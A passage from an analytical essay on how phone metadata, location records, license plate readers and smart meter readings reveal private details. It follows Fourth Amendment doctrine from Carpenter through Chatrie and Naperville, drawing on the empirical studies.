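In his declaration, Felten addresses the factual question that divided Leon and Pauley, arguing that metadata is often "a proxy for content". Some telephone numbers, such as hotlines for rape victims or for reporting tax fraud, have only one purpose. A record of a 30-minute call to one of them contains none of the words spoken, but it reveals the topic, which most people would consider extremely private. Sometimes the number is more informative than the message. In 2013 people could give $10 to the Red Cross by texting HAITI to 90999, and could similarly support churches, Planned Parenthood or a presidential candidate. Donors to the same cause all send the same prescribed text, so the number alone shows whom they are supporting.

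Several calls together can reveal something that no single call would. In one of Felten's hypothetical examples, a young woman calls her gynecologist and then immediately calls her mother. Next she calls a man she has often spoken to after 11 p.m. in the past few months, and finally a family planning center that also offers abortions.

On its own, the first call could be about a routine appointment, and daughters call their mothers for many reasons. The timing suggests that something the gynecologist said prompted the second call. The older records suggest the man is a partner, and the last call suggests the calls are about a pregnancy she may not want to continue. Felten writes that "a likely storyline emerges" that would be less evident from a single record.

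An analyst would need several kinds of information to reach that conclusion. The times put the calls in order, months of earlier records indicate the man's role in her life, and a directory identifies the two clinics. The analyst would also have to find out that one of the numbers belongs to her mother. The example therefore involves both gathering records over time and linking them to other sources. The woman may also have had a routine checkup and called the center on behalf of a friend. Felten says the story is likely but doesn't say how likely.

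Felten describes another way of combining records, which was not at issue in *Halkin* or *Maynard*. An analyst can study many people's records, find calling patterns that go with a trait, and then look for those patterns in one person's records. Researchers had used call records in this way to distinguish business lines from personal ones and to estimate callers' personality traits. The method is essentially a decoder, and it makes each caller's records more revealing when the analyst also has other people's. The judges in *Moalin* likewise said that the NSA's possession of millions of other people's records made its collection of Moalin's own more revealing.

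Felten's declaration argued that agencies turn to metadata first because computers can sort it easily, while automated transcription of calls was still "difficult and error-prone". The point about transcription is now dated, since software transcribes speech cheaply and well, and a language model can summarize the result. His argument that call records are hard to conceal has held up better. Encryption hides the words of a call but not its participants, time or length. Tools such as Tor, which hides who is communicating by relaying traffic through several volunteers' computers, were too slow for live conversation. Felten concluded that the only reliable way to avoid leaving call records was not to make calls.

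### A test with 823 volunteers

Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell of Stanford University tested claims like Felten's on real phone logs in *Evaluating the Privacy Properties of Telephone Metadata*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2016.

The volunteers installed an Android app called MetaPhone, which sent their call and text logs to the researchers. They also had to have a Facebook account so the researchers could check some of their guesses against what the volunteers had said about themselves (Sophos, *Basic phone logs can reveal intimate details, study finds*, 2016). Over eight months, 823 adults from 45 states, Washington, D.C. and Puerto Rico took part (Akpan, *The secret things you give away through your phone metadata*, 2016). Each contributed about six months of logs (Stanford News, 2016).

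The logs covered 251,788 calls and 1,234,231 texts, or about 306 calls and 1,500 texts per person, and contained 62,229 different phone numbers. The app recorded the numbers, times, call durations and text lengths, but not the call audio or the words in the texts.

To find out whose numbers these were, the researchers first looked up a random 30,000 of them on Facebook, Yelp and Google Places, and matched 32% to a person or business. When they added 70 minutes of Google searches and a $19.95 public records service, the share rose to 82%. That is too little time to search for 30,000 numbers by hand, so the higher figure presumably comes from a much smaller sample. In an earlier trial, described in Web Policy's *MetaPhone* (2013), the same three directories had identified 27.1% of 5,000 numbers.

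The researchers matched numbers from their volunteers' call logs to names. Most of those numbers would belong to people and businesses that the volunteers had contacted, so the Daily Dot was wrong to report that the researchers had identified most of the volunteers. The result still weakens the government's reassurance that it was not collecting names, because an analyst could get many of the names for free.

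The researchers also tried to identify each participant's romantic partner and checked their answers against Facebook relationship statuses. They were right 80% of the time using call volume and 76% of the time using the number of texts per day. The logs contained at least 75 different numbers per participant on average, so a random guess would almost never have been right.

The evidence on sensitive traits is more mixed. Mutchler's 2014 post gives preliminary results for the first 546 participants. The team identified 18% of the numbers these people had been in contact with and looked for organizations that suggested something sensitive. Of the participants, 57% had at least one call with a health service, 40% with a financial service, 8% with a religious organization and 7% with a gun dealer or repair shop. (Akpan gives the first two figures as shares of calls, but they are shares of participants.)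 The team could test its guesses about religion on only 15 people, who had calls with a religious organization and stated their religious status on Facebook. It assumed that each person belonged to the religion they called most, and was right about 11 of them.

The researchers also described five participants whose calls formed a telling pattern.

| Participant's contacts | Inference | Did the researchers confirm it? |
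|---|---|---|
| Several neurology practices, a pharmacy for specialty drugs, a service that helps patients manage rare conditions, and the hotline of a drug that treats only relapsing multiple sclerosis | Has multiple sclerosis | No, they did not ask |
| Cardiologists, a medical laboratory, a pharmacy and a hotline for a heart monitoring device | Has a cardiac arrhythmia | Yes, from public information |
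| A store specializing in AR rifles, and customer service at a manufacturer of such rifles | Owns an AR rifle | Yes, from public information |
| A home improvement store, locksmiths, a hydroponics dealer and a head shop, all within three weeks | Is starting to grow marijuana | No, they did not ask |
| A long early morning call with her sister, then several calls to Planned Parenthood over about six weeks | Was pregnant and had an abortion | No, they did not ask |

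The team also used the logs to estimate how many people the NSA's searches could have covered. Akpan reports that a three-hop search from one suspect could have included about 20 million people. Chicago Policy Review's *Metadata* (2016) gives an estimate of about 25,000 under the later limits of two hops and 18 months of records.

### Error rates and directories

The five cases don't establish an error rate. That would require at least precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases that are flagged. With two inferences confirmed and three unchecked, precision among these five could range from 40% to 100%. Even this estimate is of little use for judging inferences from calling patterns in general, because the researchers picked cases that looked especially clear. Recall is unknown, since nobody counted the participants who had a heart condition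 and never phoned a hotline about it.

Low precision would matter most in a database of nearly everyone. Suppose, with invented figures, that one person in 1,000 grows marijuana at home, that 90% of growers make calls like those in the table, and that 1% of other people do so for unrelated reasons. In a population of one million, 900 growers and 9,990 other people would fit the pattern. If an investigator flagged all of them, only about 8% would be growers, even though the pattern looks incriminating in any one case.

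The researchers were fairly careful in their claims. When an interviewer on WNYC Studios' *Not So Private Metadata* said that one participant had ended a pregnancy, Mayer called it "a plausible inference". In a passage from the paper that Boing Boing (2016) quotes, they acknowledge "a small and unrepresentative dataset" and call for better records to test inferences against. The small sample matters in the religion test, where 11 correct out of 15 gives a usual 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 89%. If most of the 15 shared one religion, always guessing that religion might have been just as accurate.

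One reply is that most of the information came from public directories. Looking up a number to find that it belongs to a cardiology clinic leaves little room for statistical error, and the researchers measured how often they could find a match. Once they knew whom a participant had called, they often had little left to infer, since a call to a hotline for a drug that treats one disease has few possible topics.

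I think this reply is right about topics, but it leaves open how the caller is connected to them.

The person who phoned the multiple sclerosis hotline could be a patient, a patient's daughter or a nurse, and a business directory would not show which.

The reply also affects which version of the mosaic theory the study supports. In both confirmed cases, one contact revealed most of the secret: the hotline for the heart monitor and the rifle maker's customer service line. A single record like that is revealing as soon as someone looks up the number. This supports the per-record reading, and deleting old records sooner would do little to help. The marijuana case is a much purer mosaic, because many people call a locksmith or a home improvement store, but the researchers never confirmed it. Their best evidence that quantity matters is the partner test, which relied on how often people called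 or texted each other and needed no directory.

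## Phone location and license plate records from Carpenter to Chatrie

Each time a cell phone connects to one of a phone company's antennas, or cell sites, the company logs the time and the site, which places the phone within a certain area. Companies use these cell-site records for purposes such as finding weak spots in their networks. Police can request them months later to find out where someone was.

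Police investigating a string of robberies at Radio Shack stores obtained phone location records for a suspect, Timothy Carpenter, without a warrant. The records placed Carpenter near a robbery when it happened. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that obtaining the records was a search.

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, read the concurring opinions in *Jones* as showing that people can reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements". A phone reveals more of those movements than a car does, because people leave their cars outside but carry their phones into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. Police also have to choose whom to track before they attach a GPS device, whereas a phone company already holds past records on all its customers. Roberts declined to extend the third-party doctrine to these records because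 he thought they were far more revealing than dialed numbers or bank records, and that people could hardly avoid creating them.

The contrast with dialed numbers is less clear than he suggested. One call to the hotline for a drug that treats a single disease can reveal a diagnosis. Cell-site records become revealing mostly in bulk, because each reading in *Carpenter* covered between one-eighth of a square mile and four square miles, too large an area to show whether someone was at a clinic or the coffee shop next door.

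Roberts did not say how many records police must access before it counts as a search. One phone company had turned over 127 days of records, but the order to another covered only seven. He wrote in a footnote that accessing seven days of records counted as a search, and left open whether police could obtain records for some shorter period without any Fourth Amendment scrutiny.

### The dispute over what *Carpenter* adopted

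In the next two years, some lower courts accepted the mosaic theory and others rejected it. Tokson discussed this split in answer to questions from Kerr. Both the seven-day footnote and the phrase about "the whole" of a person's movements suggest a threshold. If one reading were enough for a search, the Court would have had little reason to set shorter periods aside. But courts often decide no more than a case requires, so the Court may have left the question of shorter periods open without implying an answer.

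*The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps*, a law review note, argues that the Court did adopt a mosaic theory in *Carpenter*, but one that depends on the type of data police obtain, not the amount. On this view, which is close to the per-record reading, the mosaic theory explains why a type of record deserves protection. Other scholars found a list of factors in the opinion. Roberts ended by citing the records' "deeply revealing nature", their depth, breadth and reach, and the fact that phones create them automatically. On this interpretation, the quantity of data is relevant, but no particular amount decides a case.

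The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Richmond, Virginia, took the threshold reading furthest. *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021) concerned a program in which planes photographed about 32 square miles of Baltimore every second. People and cars appeared only as blurred dots, but the court held that accessing the images was a search because police could follow the dots from image to image and make deductions from the whole of someone's movements. It drew this reasoning from *Maynard*.

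### Two hours around a robbery

On May 20, 2019, a man with a gun took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Witnesses and camera footage indicated that he was talking on a cell phone, but police had no suspect. So they obtained a geofence warrant, which sets a boundary on a map and requires a company to hand over data about the phones inside it. Google received 982 such warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Chatrie*.

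The data came from Location History, a Google service that over 500 million people had turned on. It combined GPS, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and cell-site signals to locate a phone to within about 20 meters, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on.

Google first gave police data, without names, on 19 users who had been within 150 meters of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. The police narrowed these to nine, and Google provided those users' movements over two hours, including movements outside that area. The police then chose three of the nine, and Google supplied their names. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and left for a residential neighborhood right afterward.

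Removing the names may not have protected the other users much. A two-hour trail has about 60 points, and de Montjoye and colleagues had found that four much less precise points were usually enough to single someone out. Because the points in a trail are only minutes apart, most show the phone near its previous location and so help less to single out the user. But a trail that ends at a house often reveals who lives there. The trails of three of the nine users led to or from homes, a school or a hospital.

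A Fourth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 in 2024 that the police had not conducted a search. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Accessing Google Location History Records Is Not a Search*, a post by Kerr, quotes the main reasoning. Judge Richardson applied *Beautiful Struggle* and found that two hours of location data were too little to form a mosaic. He reasoned that someone who visits an apartment might be having an affair, meeting a friend for coffee, or buying a couch, and that a single gym visit doesn't show whether someone goes regularly or is trying to keep a New Year's resolution. Judge Wynn dissented, arguing that two hours could expose a romantic meeting or a medical appointment.

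Richardson's examples are good, and they show the same gap that the Stanford phone study left between knowing whom someone called and knowing why. But an uncertain inference can still do harm, and people may want to keep the apartment visit itself private, whatever its purpose. When the full court reheard the case, its judges split 7–7 on whether there had been a search.

### Why two hours were enough

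The Supreme Court decided *Chatrie* on June 29, 2026. Six justices agreed that the police had conducted a search, and Justice Kagan wrote for five of them. She sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the Fourth Circuit.

Kagan argued that everything that mattered in *Carpenter* applied at least as strongly to Location History. Google typically recorded a phone's position 720 times a day, compared with 101 times for Carpenter's cell-site records, and recorded it more precisely. A Google reading with a radius of 20 meters covers about 1,260 square meters, while the smallest cell-site area in *Carpenter* covered about 324,000. The Google reading therefore narrowed down a phone's position roughly 250 times further, which is about eight more bits of information. But police had obtained far fewer readings from Location History. At those daily rates, two hours of Location History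 contains 60 readings, compared with about 700 in a week of cell-site records.

The government relied mainly on that difference in time. It argued that short-term movements reveal little about a person's life, and asked for what Kagan called a "grace period" of some number of hours. Kagan gave several reasons for refusing.

She wrote that short records can be very revealing, and repeated Justice Sotomayor's examples from *Jones* of trips to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic. With a geofence, police can start from the clinic, or from a gun show or a political rally, and find out who was there. She added that the Court had never waited until an intrusion "goes too far" to apply the Fourth Amendment. Recording just 18 minutes of conversation was a search in *Katz*, and an officer who barely opens a front door and sees only a rug has still searched the house.

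Conversations and the insides of homes were already protected for other reasons, so the wiretap and rug examples show only that quantity doesn't matter once something is private. They don't establish that two hours of someone's location is private.

Kagan's point about the database comes closer to filling this gap. There are 4,380 separate two-hour periods in a year, and most of them would show an ordinary person sleeping, working or at home. Three and a half weeks after the robbery, the police could choose the two hours around it because Google had stored all the others too. A time limit on what they took therefore hardly limited their power. Kagan called it "more a practical benefit to the government", since hindsight let police take only the part they wanted. She worried that the government could consult a complete record of nearly everyone's movements, which she compared to a panopticon,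 a prison in which one guard can watch every inmate.

In a footnote, she asked where a grace period would end. If police could take six hours of data freely, could an officer request 6 a.m. to noon and then 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.? Her questions closely resemble the puzzles Kerr raised against the mosaic theory in 2012. Kerr supported the government in *Chatrie*, but in his *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026), he urged the Court not to rely on how short the period was. The Court agreed with him that it should avoid a time limit, but it chose to protect all the records rather than none.

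Kagan also thought officers need to know the rule before they act. At oral argument the government conceded that tracking someone into a private home for two hours would "probably" be a search, but said Chatrie had not gone home. Police can't know where a phone went until they look, so under a rule that depends on what they find, they would learn too late whether they had needed a warrant.

### The other justices

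Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, agreed with Kagan but would also have ruled that the warrant was invalid, at least for the stages after the first. The warrant said only that officers would "attempt" to narrow the list of phones, and gave no criteria. The officers had in fact asked for expanded data and account information on all 19 users, and reduced the number because Google insisted. A Google employee had therefore imposed the limit that a judge was supposed to impose. This matters in any system that relies on releasing data in stages, because someone has to decide whose data is released next.

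Justice Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search but rejected the expectation-of-privacy test. He asked why following Chatrie digitally for an hour or two would invade his privacy when an officer could tail him for as long. Gorsuch would ask instead whether the government had searched something that belonged to Chatrie. Google called the data "your" information in its terms and let users edit, export or delete it, so he considered it one of Chatrie's "effects", much like a paper diary.

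On this view, protection depends on rights over the record, not on the record's length or sensitivity. This avoids the threshold problem, but phone customers can't normally edit their cell-site logs, and many have never heard of them. A digital mind might have no rights at all over its operator's resource logs, however much those logs revealed.

Justice Alito dissented in *Chatrie* because he thought two hours of tracking was "surely" too short. He had written in *Jones* that four weeks was surely too long, and he accepted that it might be hard to say exactly where the line fell between them. He blamed *Carpenter* for that difficulty and thought the majority was discarding the limits that had made *Carpenter* narrow. The geofence in *Chatrie* centered on a public place. Most Google users had never turned on Location History, so Chatrie had shared his data more freely than Carpenter had. If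 a geofence caught someone in a private place, Alito would have excluded only that part of the evidence. This is one answer to Kerr's question about remedies, though it would leave police the rest of the record.

Alito also pointed out that the majority had its own problems deciding where to draw lines. Bank records can show which doctors a person pays and which churches they support, yet police don't need a warrant for them. He asked about Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments, and noted that one company may hold location, payment and shopping data on the same person and has reasons to combine them. Under Kagan's rule, courts don't have to decide how many hours of location data to allow, but they get little help with these other records. Her opinion describes phone location as much more revealing than bank records, but a year of card payments may well reveal more than two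 hours of location data.

Alito further objected that the decision would probably make no difference to Chatrie, because courts usually admit evidence that police obtained by relying on a warrant in good faith. Google had also moved Location History onto users' devices in July 2025, and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Justice Thomas joined this part of the dissent. Justice Barrett joined most of the rest, but wrote separately that she had "no quarrel" with *Carpenter* and thought Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed his public movements.

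### Whether *Chatrie* ends the mosaic theory

The law firm Stevens & Lee wrote in *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* that the decision "may spell the practical end" of the mosaic theory. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove made a similar point about time on TeachPrivacy (2026), writing that the length of surveillance doesn't settle whether there was a search.

The threshold reading no longer holds for phone location. A prosecutor can't defend a request by saying that it covered only a few hours, and a judge doesn't have to count the hours.

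The mosaic theory is broader than the threshold reading, though, and the majority still needed it. As Gorsuch's question about the officer on foot shows, if two hours of a person's movements were private in themselves, it would be hard to explain why an officer may follow someone for two hours without a warrant. Kagan left that rule in place but distinguished phone records, partly because phones go into private places and partly because police can draw on a complete, searchable history. The second reason depends on what many records can show together.

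Suppose a shopping mall's Wi-Fi system located every phone in the building to within 20 meters and erased the data after two hours. If police obtained one visitor's log, they would have about as much data as they got on Chatrie. But there would be no long-term record of the visitor's movements to choose from, so Kagan's point about the database would not apply. Her holding refers broadly to records of a cell phone's location, so it might still cover the log, but the case for protecting it would be weaker unless the visit itself was sensitive.

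After *Chatrie*, how much data police could have obtained matters more than how much they did obtain. This comes close to answering Kerr's question of whether a mosaic exists before the government combines the records. For phone location, it is enough that the company holds the full set and the government takes some of it. The same reasoning would apply naturally to an operator that keeps complete logs of a digital mind's computation. Someone who asked for only three seconds of the logs, around a moment of their choosing, could not show that the request was minor just by pointing to its length.

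Commentators disagree about how far the decision reaches. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls it "narrow and incremental". In Stanford Law School's *Stanford's Orin Kerr on Court's Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, Kerr calls it surprising and expansive, and suggests that people may now have more constitutional privacy on their phones than in their homes. *When Can the Government Get Your Data?* (Solove, 2026) calls it the most important Fourth Amendment case of the century.

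### License plate readers

The disagreement soon moved to automated license plate readers, which photograph passing cars and record each plate with the time and place. Many police departments use cameras from the company Flock Safety. An officer can type in a plate number and find where the cameras have recorded the car, so the searches reveal past locations, as they did in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*. But the cameras record cars only on roads, and only where the cameras are installed.

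In Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026), Kerr describes the first ruling after *Chatrie* that he knew of, *United States v. Riley*, which favored the government. Police investigating two kidnappings had queried the camera databases of two California cities and obtained four photographs from each. In September a federal court held that this was not a Fourth Amendment search, because the photographs could not produce an "all-encompassing record" of the defendant's whereabouts and nothing showed that police could reconstruct complete routes, even with other sources.

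On October 1, Judge Sara Hill ruled the other way in Oklahoma and threw out plate reader evidence in a methamphetamine case against Melisa Kyle. The deputy had looked up Kyle's car, in Hill's words, "for no apparent reason" other than its California plate. The search returned a month of data with more than fifty sightings in several states (Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). Hill cited *Chatrie* repeatedly and said the practice approached a dragnet (Smalley (2026), in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence*). Flock expects a higher court to overturn the decision (Constantin (2026), in *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional*).

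The table compares the amounts of data. The first two counts multiply the daily averages in *Chatrie* by the time covered.

| Case | Kind of record | Time covered | Approximate readings | Did the court find a search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter* (2018) | Cell-site records | 7 days | 700 | Yes |
| *Chatrie* (June 2026) | Google Location History | 2 hours | 60 | Yes |
| *Riley* (September 2026) | License plate photographs | Two investigations | 8 | No |
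| Kyle's case (October 2026) | License plate sightings | 1 month | More than 50 | Yes |

Kyle's month of sightings contained roughly as many readings as Chatrie's two hours, but Chatrie's formed an almost continuous path, while Kyle's averaged fewer than two a day. Kyle's readings could suggest a pattern of long trips between states, but would reveal little about where she slept or whom she visited.

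The two plate reader rulings are easy to reconcile on the threshold reading, since eight photographs could fall below the threshold and fifty sightings above it. They might also be consistent with Kagan's reasoning, but only if the databases differed enough. Cameras in two cities can record much less than a network covering several states. If the police in both cases could have searched the same large network, the small number of photographs in *Riley* should not have mattered so much.

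Hill also warned that, as cameras spread, the system could become like "a fleet of drones hovering over an entire city", which would be very close to the planes in *Beautiful Struggle*. That fear about the technology's future is reasonable, but it is a weaker basis for judging a deputy's use of the cameras that already existed.

In late November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama was not persuaded by Hill's reasoning. A defendant accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex had asked him to exclude evidence from a plate reader search. Lewis refused, Sanders reports, citing the rule from *Knotts* about travel on public roads.

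Both judges could find support for their view of that rule in *Chatrie*. Kagan limited *Knotts* to the crude beeper the police used, which helps Hill. She also stressed that phones, unlike the car in *Knotts*, go into private places, which helps Lewis. But if the rule about public roads had no limit, a month of sightings would be no more of a search than a single one, even with a camera on every corner. That is hard to reconcile with *Carpenter*, in which Roberts endorsed the view that long-term tracking of a car can be a search even though the car is in public.

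Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, argues that recent federal and state cases indicate the cameras are unconstitutional. He reports that more than 80 cities have canceled or declined to renew contracts for plate readers, amid protests and cases of officers using the systems to stalk women. Defenders cite studies suggesting the cameras reduce car thefts. Tokson published the article two weeks before Lewis's ruling, and its title makes the trend sound more settled than it was. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) had noted a month earlier that almost all state and federal courts to consider the question had found no search. But most of those courts ruled before *Chatrie*, so a count of decisions probably understates the challengers' chances.

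Trial judges' rulings don't bind other courts, so the appeals matter more. The Eleventh Circuit, whose decisions bind federal judges in Alabama, heard a plate reader case on July 29 and had not ruled by mid-September. A challenge to the cameras in Norfolk, Virginia, was before the Fourth Circuit in July, according to WV MetroNews' *Does Chatrie Put Flock Cameras on Constitutional Thin Ice?* (2026). The Fourth Circuit has its own precedent in *Beautiful Struggle*, so its judges will have to decide how closely a network of roadside cameras resembles a plane that photographs the whole city every second.

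## Household electricity readings

An electricity meter records activity at home, while phone and license plate records show where people go. Of all everyday records, meter readings are the most similar to the resource log of a computation. They show how much power a household used and when, but not what the power was for. A traditional meter gives the utility one total a month, while a smart meter automatically sends readings taken at much shorter intervals.

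### Separating a total into appliances

Any reading is a sum. If p₁ is the power going to the refrigerator, p₂ the power going to the kettle, and so on, the meter measures only

P = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Load separation estimates each device's electricity use from the household total. *Detecting Activities of Daily Living and Routine Behaviours in Dementia Patients* (2019), a study of how to monitor patients who live alone, divides this process into four stages: collecting readings, detecting events, extracting features and classifying devices.

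Suppose a meter records a house's total power use every second. The total jumps from 150 watts to 2,150, then drops back three minutes later. A program first finds these two changes. It then extracts their features, a sudden rise of 2,000 watts and an equal fall after three minutes. Finally, it compares these features with a library of known appliances and identifies a kettle. An electric heater might draw the same power but would usually run for longer. If the refrigerator's motor starts while the kettle is on, the total rises by another 100 watts or so, and the program has to match that rise with a similar fall later.

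With a reading every 15 minutes, the jumps disappear. The kettle's 100 watt-hours raise the average for the quarter-hour by 400 watts. A 1,200-watt microwave running for five minutes would raise it by the same amount, as would a 400-watt device running for the full 15 minutes. Nobody could identify the kettle's use from a monthly total.

In real homes, some appliances become harder to detect as meter readings get further apart. *Appliance Detection Using Very Low-Frequency Smart Meter Time Series* (2023) compared programs that detect appliances from readings taken 1, 10, 15 and 30 minutes apart. Going from 1 minute to 30 lowered the average detection score by almost 0.1, where 1 is perfect, and lowered the best program's score by 0.15. Detection worsened most for appliances that run only briefly, such as kettles and microwaves. The interval made little difference for some others.

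The program in *A Deep Learning Technique using Low Sampling rate* (2021) used readings taken at one-minute intervals to identify whether an appliance was on or off with 97% accuracy. That figure overstates how well the program works, since a microwave is off nearly all day and a program that always output "off" would nearly always be right. The program's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was still 0.91, but both results come from houses that had also supplied training data.

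More frequent readings reveal more detail. The review *Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring* (2016) explains that one reading a second is enough to measure the size of each jump in power reasonably well, while finer electrical features generally require thousands of readings a second. Household meters almost never take readings that often, partly because of the cost of hardware, storage and transmission.

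### Identifying a film from a television's power use

Greveler, Glösekötter and colleagues (2012), in *Multimedia Content Identification Through Smart Meter Power Usage Profiles*, tried to find out what a television was showing. They used a working smart meter in a private house in Germany. The meter took a reading every two seconds, and from its data they could recognize 12 kinds of appliance, including the coffee machine and the cooker hood. The house's LCD television dimmed its backlight in dark scenes, so it drew about 70 watts more for a white picture than for a black one.

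The researchers first predicted how each film would affect the meter readings. Their script calculated the average brightness *b* of every frame, on a scale from 0 to 255. The television's power use rose with brightness up to a fairly dark level, *b*min, and then stayed at its maximum. The predicted power, as a fraction of that maximum, was *b*/*b*min for frames darker than *b*min and 1 for all others. They averaged 50 frames at a time, which gave one prediction for every two seconds of film, or 150 for a five-minute chunk.

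The script then slid each predicted curve along the meter's record and calculated the correlation at every position. A correlation of 1 means two curves rise and fall exactly together, and the script flagged anything above 0.85. For the openings of two films and a *Star Trek* episode, played while no major appliance was running, the correlations were between 0.93 and 0.98. Unlike a decoder, the script needed no training on the household's own data, only a copy of the film and the right value of *b*min, which it found by trying all 256 possible values.

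In a larger test, Greveler and colleagues searched for 12 film chunks among 653 video files. They write that their preferred settings identified 11 of the 12 with one false match, but their results table lists 8 of the 12 and no false matches for those settings. The settings that did find 11 produced at least four false matches.

False matches were a bigger problem in daily life. When the researchers searched whole days of readings from the household of four, ordinary appliances produced 35.5 false matches every 24 hours. A 90-minute film has 18 chunks, and the filter against false matches also discards about half of the correct ones, so an evening's film might add nine true matches, for a precision of about 20%. The researchers eliminated the false matches by requiring two chunks of the same film to match at the right distance apart. They warned that searching every film ever made might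 be much harder.

The method's success also depended on the television and the program. Of the six sets tested, a Sony produced no matches, and an LG whose power use varied by only about 1.5 watts matched one film out of three. Recorded news and talk shows were often impossible to identify because their brightness hardly changes. Live broadcasts were easier because the observer knows what each station is showing at that moment and has only a few dozen to choose from, and picking one station out of 32 takes only five bits of information.

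A later study, *Identification of TV Channel Watching from Smart Meter Data Using Energy Disaggregation*, added realistic noise from other appliances and still identified the right channel among about 20 options up to 93.6% of the time. It assumed that only one television was on and that the household's recordings lined up exactly in time with the reference recordings.

Anyone who identifies the film from the meter readings can look up its dialogue, even though the meter recorded none of it. The readings don't show who, if anyone, was watching.

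### The same number of readings at different intervals

Taking a reading every two seconds for five minutes produces only 150 readings. The table shows how much time 150 readings would cover at other intervals, and what someone might learn from them.

| Interval | Time that 150 readings cover | What they might show |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 5 minutes | Which film is playing, in good conditions |
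| 1 minute | 2.5 hours | When particular appliances went on and off |
| 15 minutes | 37.5 hours | Roughly when people were active, out or asleep |
| 1 day | About 5 months | On which days the house was probably empty |
| 1 month | 12.5 years | Unusually heavy use, or a lasting change in the household |

Collecting readings over a longer period doesn't make up for a long interval between them. Three years of 15-minute readings come to about 105,000 per household, 700 times as many as in the five-minute chunk. But a 90-minute film would span only six readings, and the changes in brightness from scene to scene would average out within each one. The extra readings can reveal habits, such as when the household usually gets up, which no five-minute record can show. Limiting how long a company keeps its readings therefore mostly protects information about habits, and limiting how often the meter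 takes them protects information about individual events. Anyone deciding how to log a data center's power would face the same choice.

How much electricity readings reveal depends on the shortest interval at which anyone stores or can intercept them. The German meter company's website showed customers an averaged curve, but Greveler's team wrote a script that downloaded the two-second data from its server. The meter also sent its readings over the internet unencrypted, although the company had promised encryption.

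### Fifteen-minute readings in Naperville

The closest precedent for power readings was *Kyllo*, the 2001 case in which police scanned a house for heat from grow lights. The scan showed only that a garage roof and one wall were hotter than the rest of the home and much warmer than the neighboring units. It couldn't detect people or conversations. The Supreme Court held that the government conducts a search when it uses a device "not in general public use" to learn details of a home that it previously could have learned only by going inside.

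The Seventh Circuit's *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018) applied this rule to electricity. Naperville, Illinois, had used an $11 million federal grant to upgrade its grid. Its public utility took readings from homes every 15 minutes and kept them for up to three years. Residents could ask for a meter with its wireless transmitter disabled, but it collected the same data, and a group of residents sued.

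Judge Kanne, writing for the court, held that collecting the readings was a search. The residents alleged that the data showed when people were home, when they slept and ate, and which appliances they used, which would make it at least as rich as the scan in *Kyllo*. By comparing months of readings with the typical power use of grow lights, police could also identify the lights far more confidently than officers with a thermal imager could. The need to infer all this from the data made no difference under *Kyllo*.

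The city argued that residents had voluntarily shared the data by buying electricity. Kanne replied that no third party was involved, because the city owned the utility. He also doubted that the third-party doctrine applied here, since "a choice to share data imposed by fiat is no choice at all."

The case had not reached trial, so the court took the residents' claims about 15-minute data as true. The appliance experiments partly support those claims, because the detection programs' scores fell only modestly even with 30-minute readings. The experiments did not test claims about when people sleep or eat.

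The residents still lost, because the court found the search reasonable even without a warrant. Utility employees collected the data without entering homes or aiming to prosecute anyone. City rules barred the utility from giving customers' data to the police without a warrant or court order. Kanne remarked that "using too much electricity is not yet a crime in Naperville." He weighed this limited intrusion against the benefits of smart meters, which help utilities restore power after outages, charge less at off-peak times and send out fewer meter readers.

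He warned that the result could change if a city collected data at shorter intervals, or if police or other officials outside the utility could get it more easily. He didn't say what interval would be too short, but two-second readings that can identify a film would be an obvious candidate.

Unlike the limit Alito had in mind in *Jones*, this one depends on the time between readings. Kanne did not ask how many months of readings would amount to a search. His limit still raises a similar puzzle about where to draw the line. The court did not decide whether collecting one total a month is a search. If it is not, collection must become a search at some interval between a month and 15 minutes, and it is unclear whether daily readings would count as one.

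The protection might also be temporary. Kerr (2018), in *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes*, noted that under the ruling, collecting the readings is a search only until smart meters come into general public use. Kanne thought they had not, since only part of a specialized industry had adopted them. It seems more sensible to ask who uses the meters to observe homes than how many homes have one. Utilities use them this way, but the general public has no routine way to read a neighbor's meter. If the test were how many homes have a meter, people would lose this protection just as the records came to cover nearly everyone.

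In Europe, customers may have little say over whether they get a smart meter. Härting (2026), in *Follow the Rechtsstaat Folge 200*, describes a ruling of November 5, 2026, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer in an Austrian case had to accept one. The normal interval in Austria is one reading a day, according to MLex's *Austrian law on smart meter data access conforms to GDPR* (2025). In an earlier advisory opinion in the case, the court's adviser found Austrian law compatible with EU privacy rules as long as customers learn in advance the specific purpose of any retrieval outside that interval.

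### Sacramento's search for heavy users

Police in California already had the kind of access Kanne had warned about. For more than a decade, the Sacramento Municipal Utility District and police searched residents' smart meter data for signs of cannabis growing without suspecting anyone in particular, according to EFF, the digital rights group that represented the people who sued. Ban the Cams' *Judge rules police can't use electricity data to hunt pot grows* (2025), a repost of an AsAmNews article, reports that the utility, which has 650,000 customers, gave police over 33,000 tips. That is about one tip for every twenty customers, though some customers may account for several.

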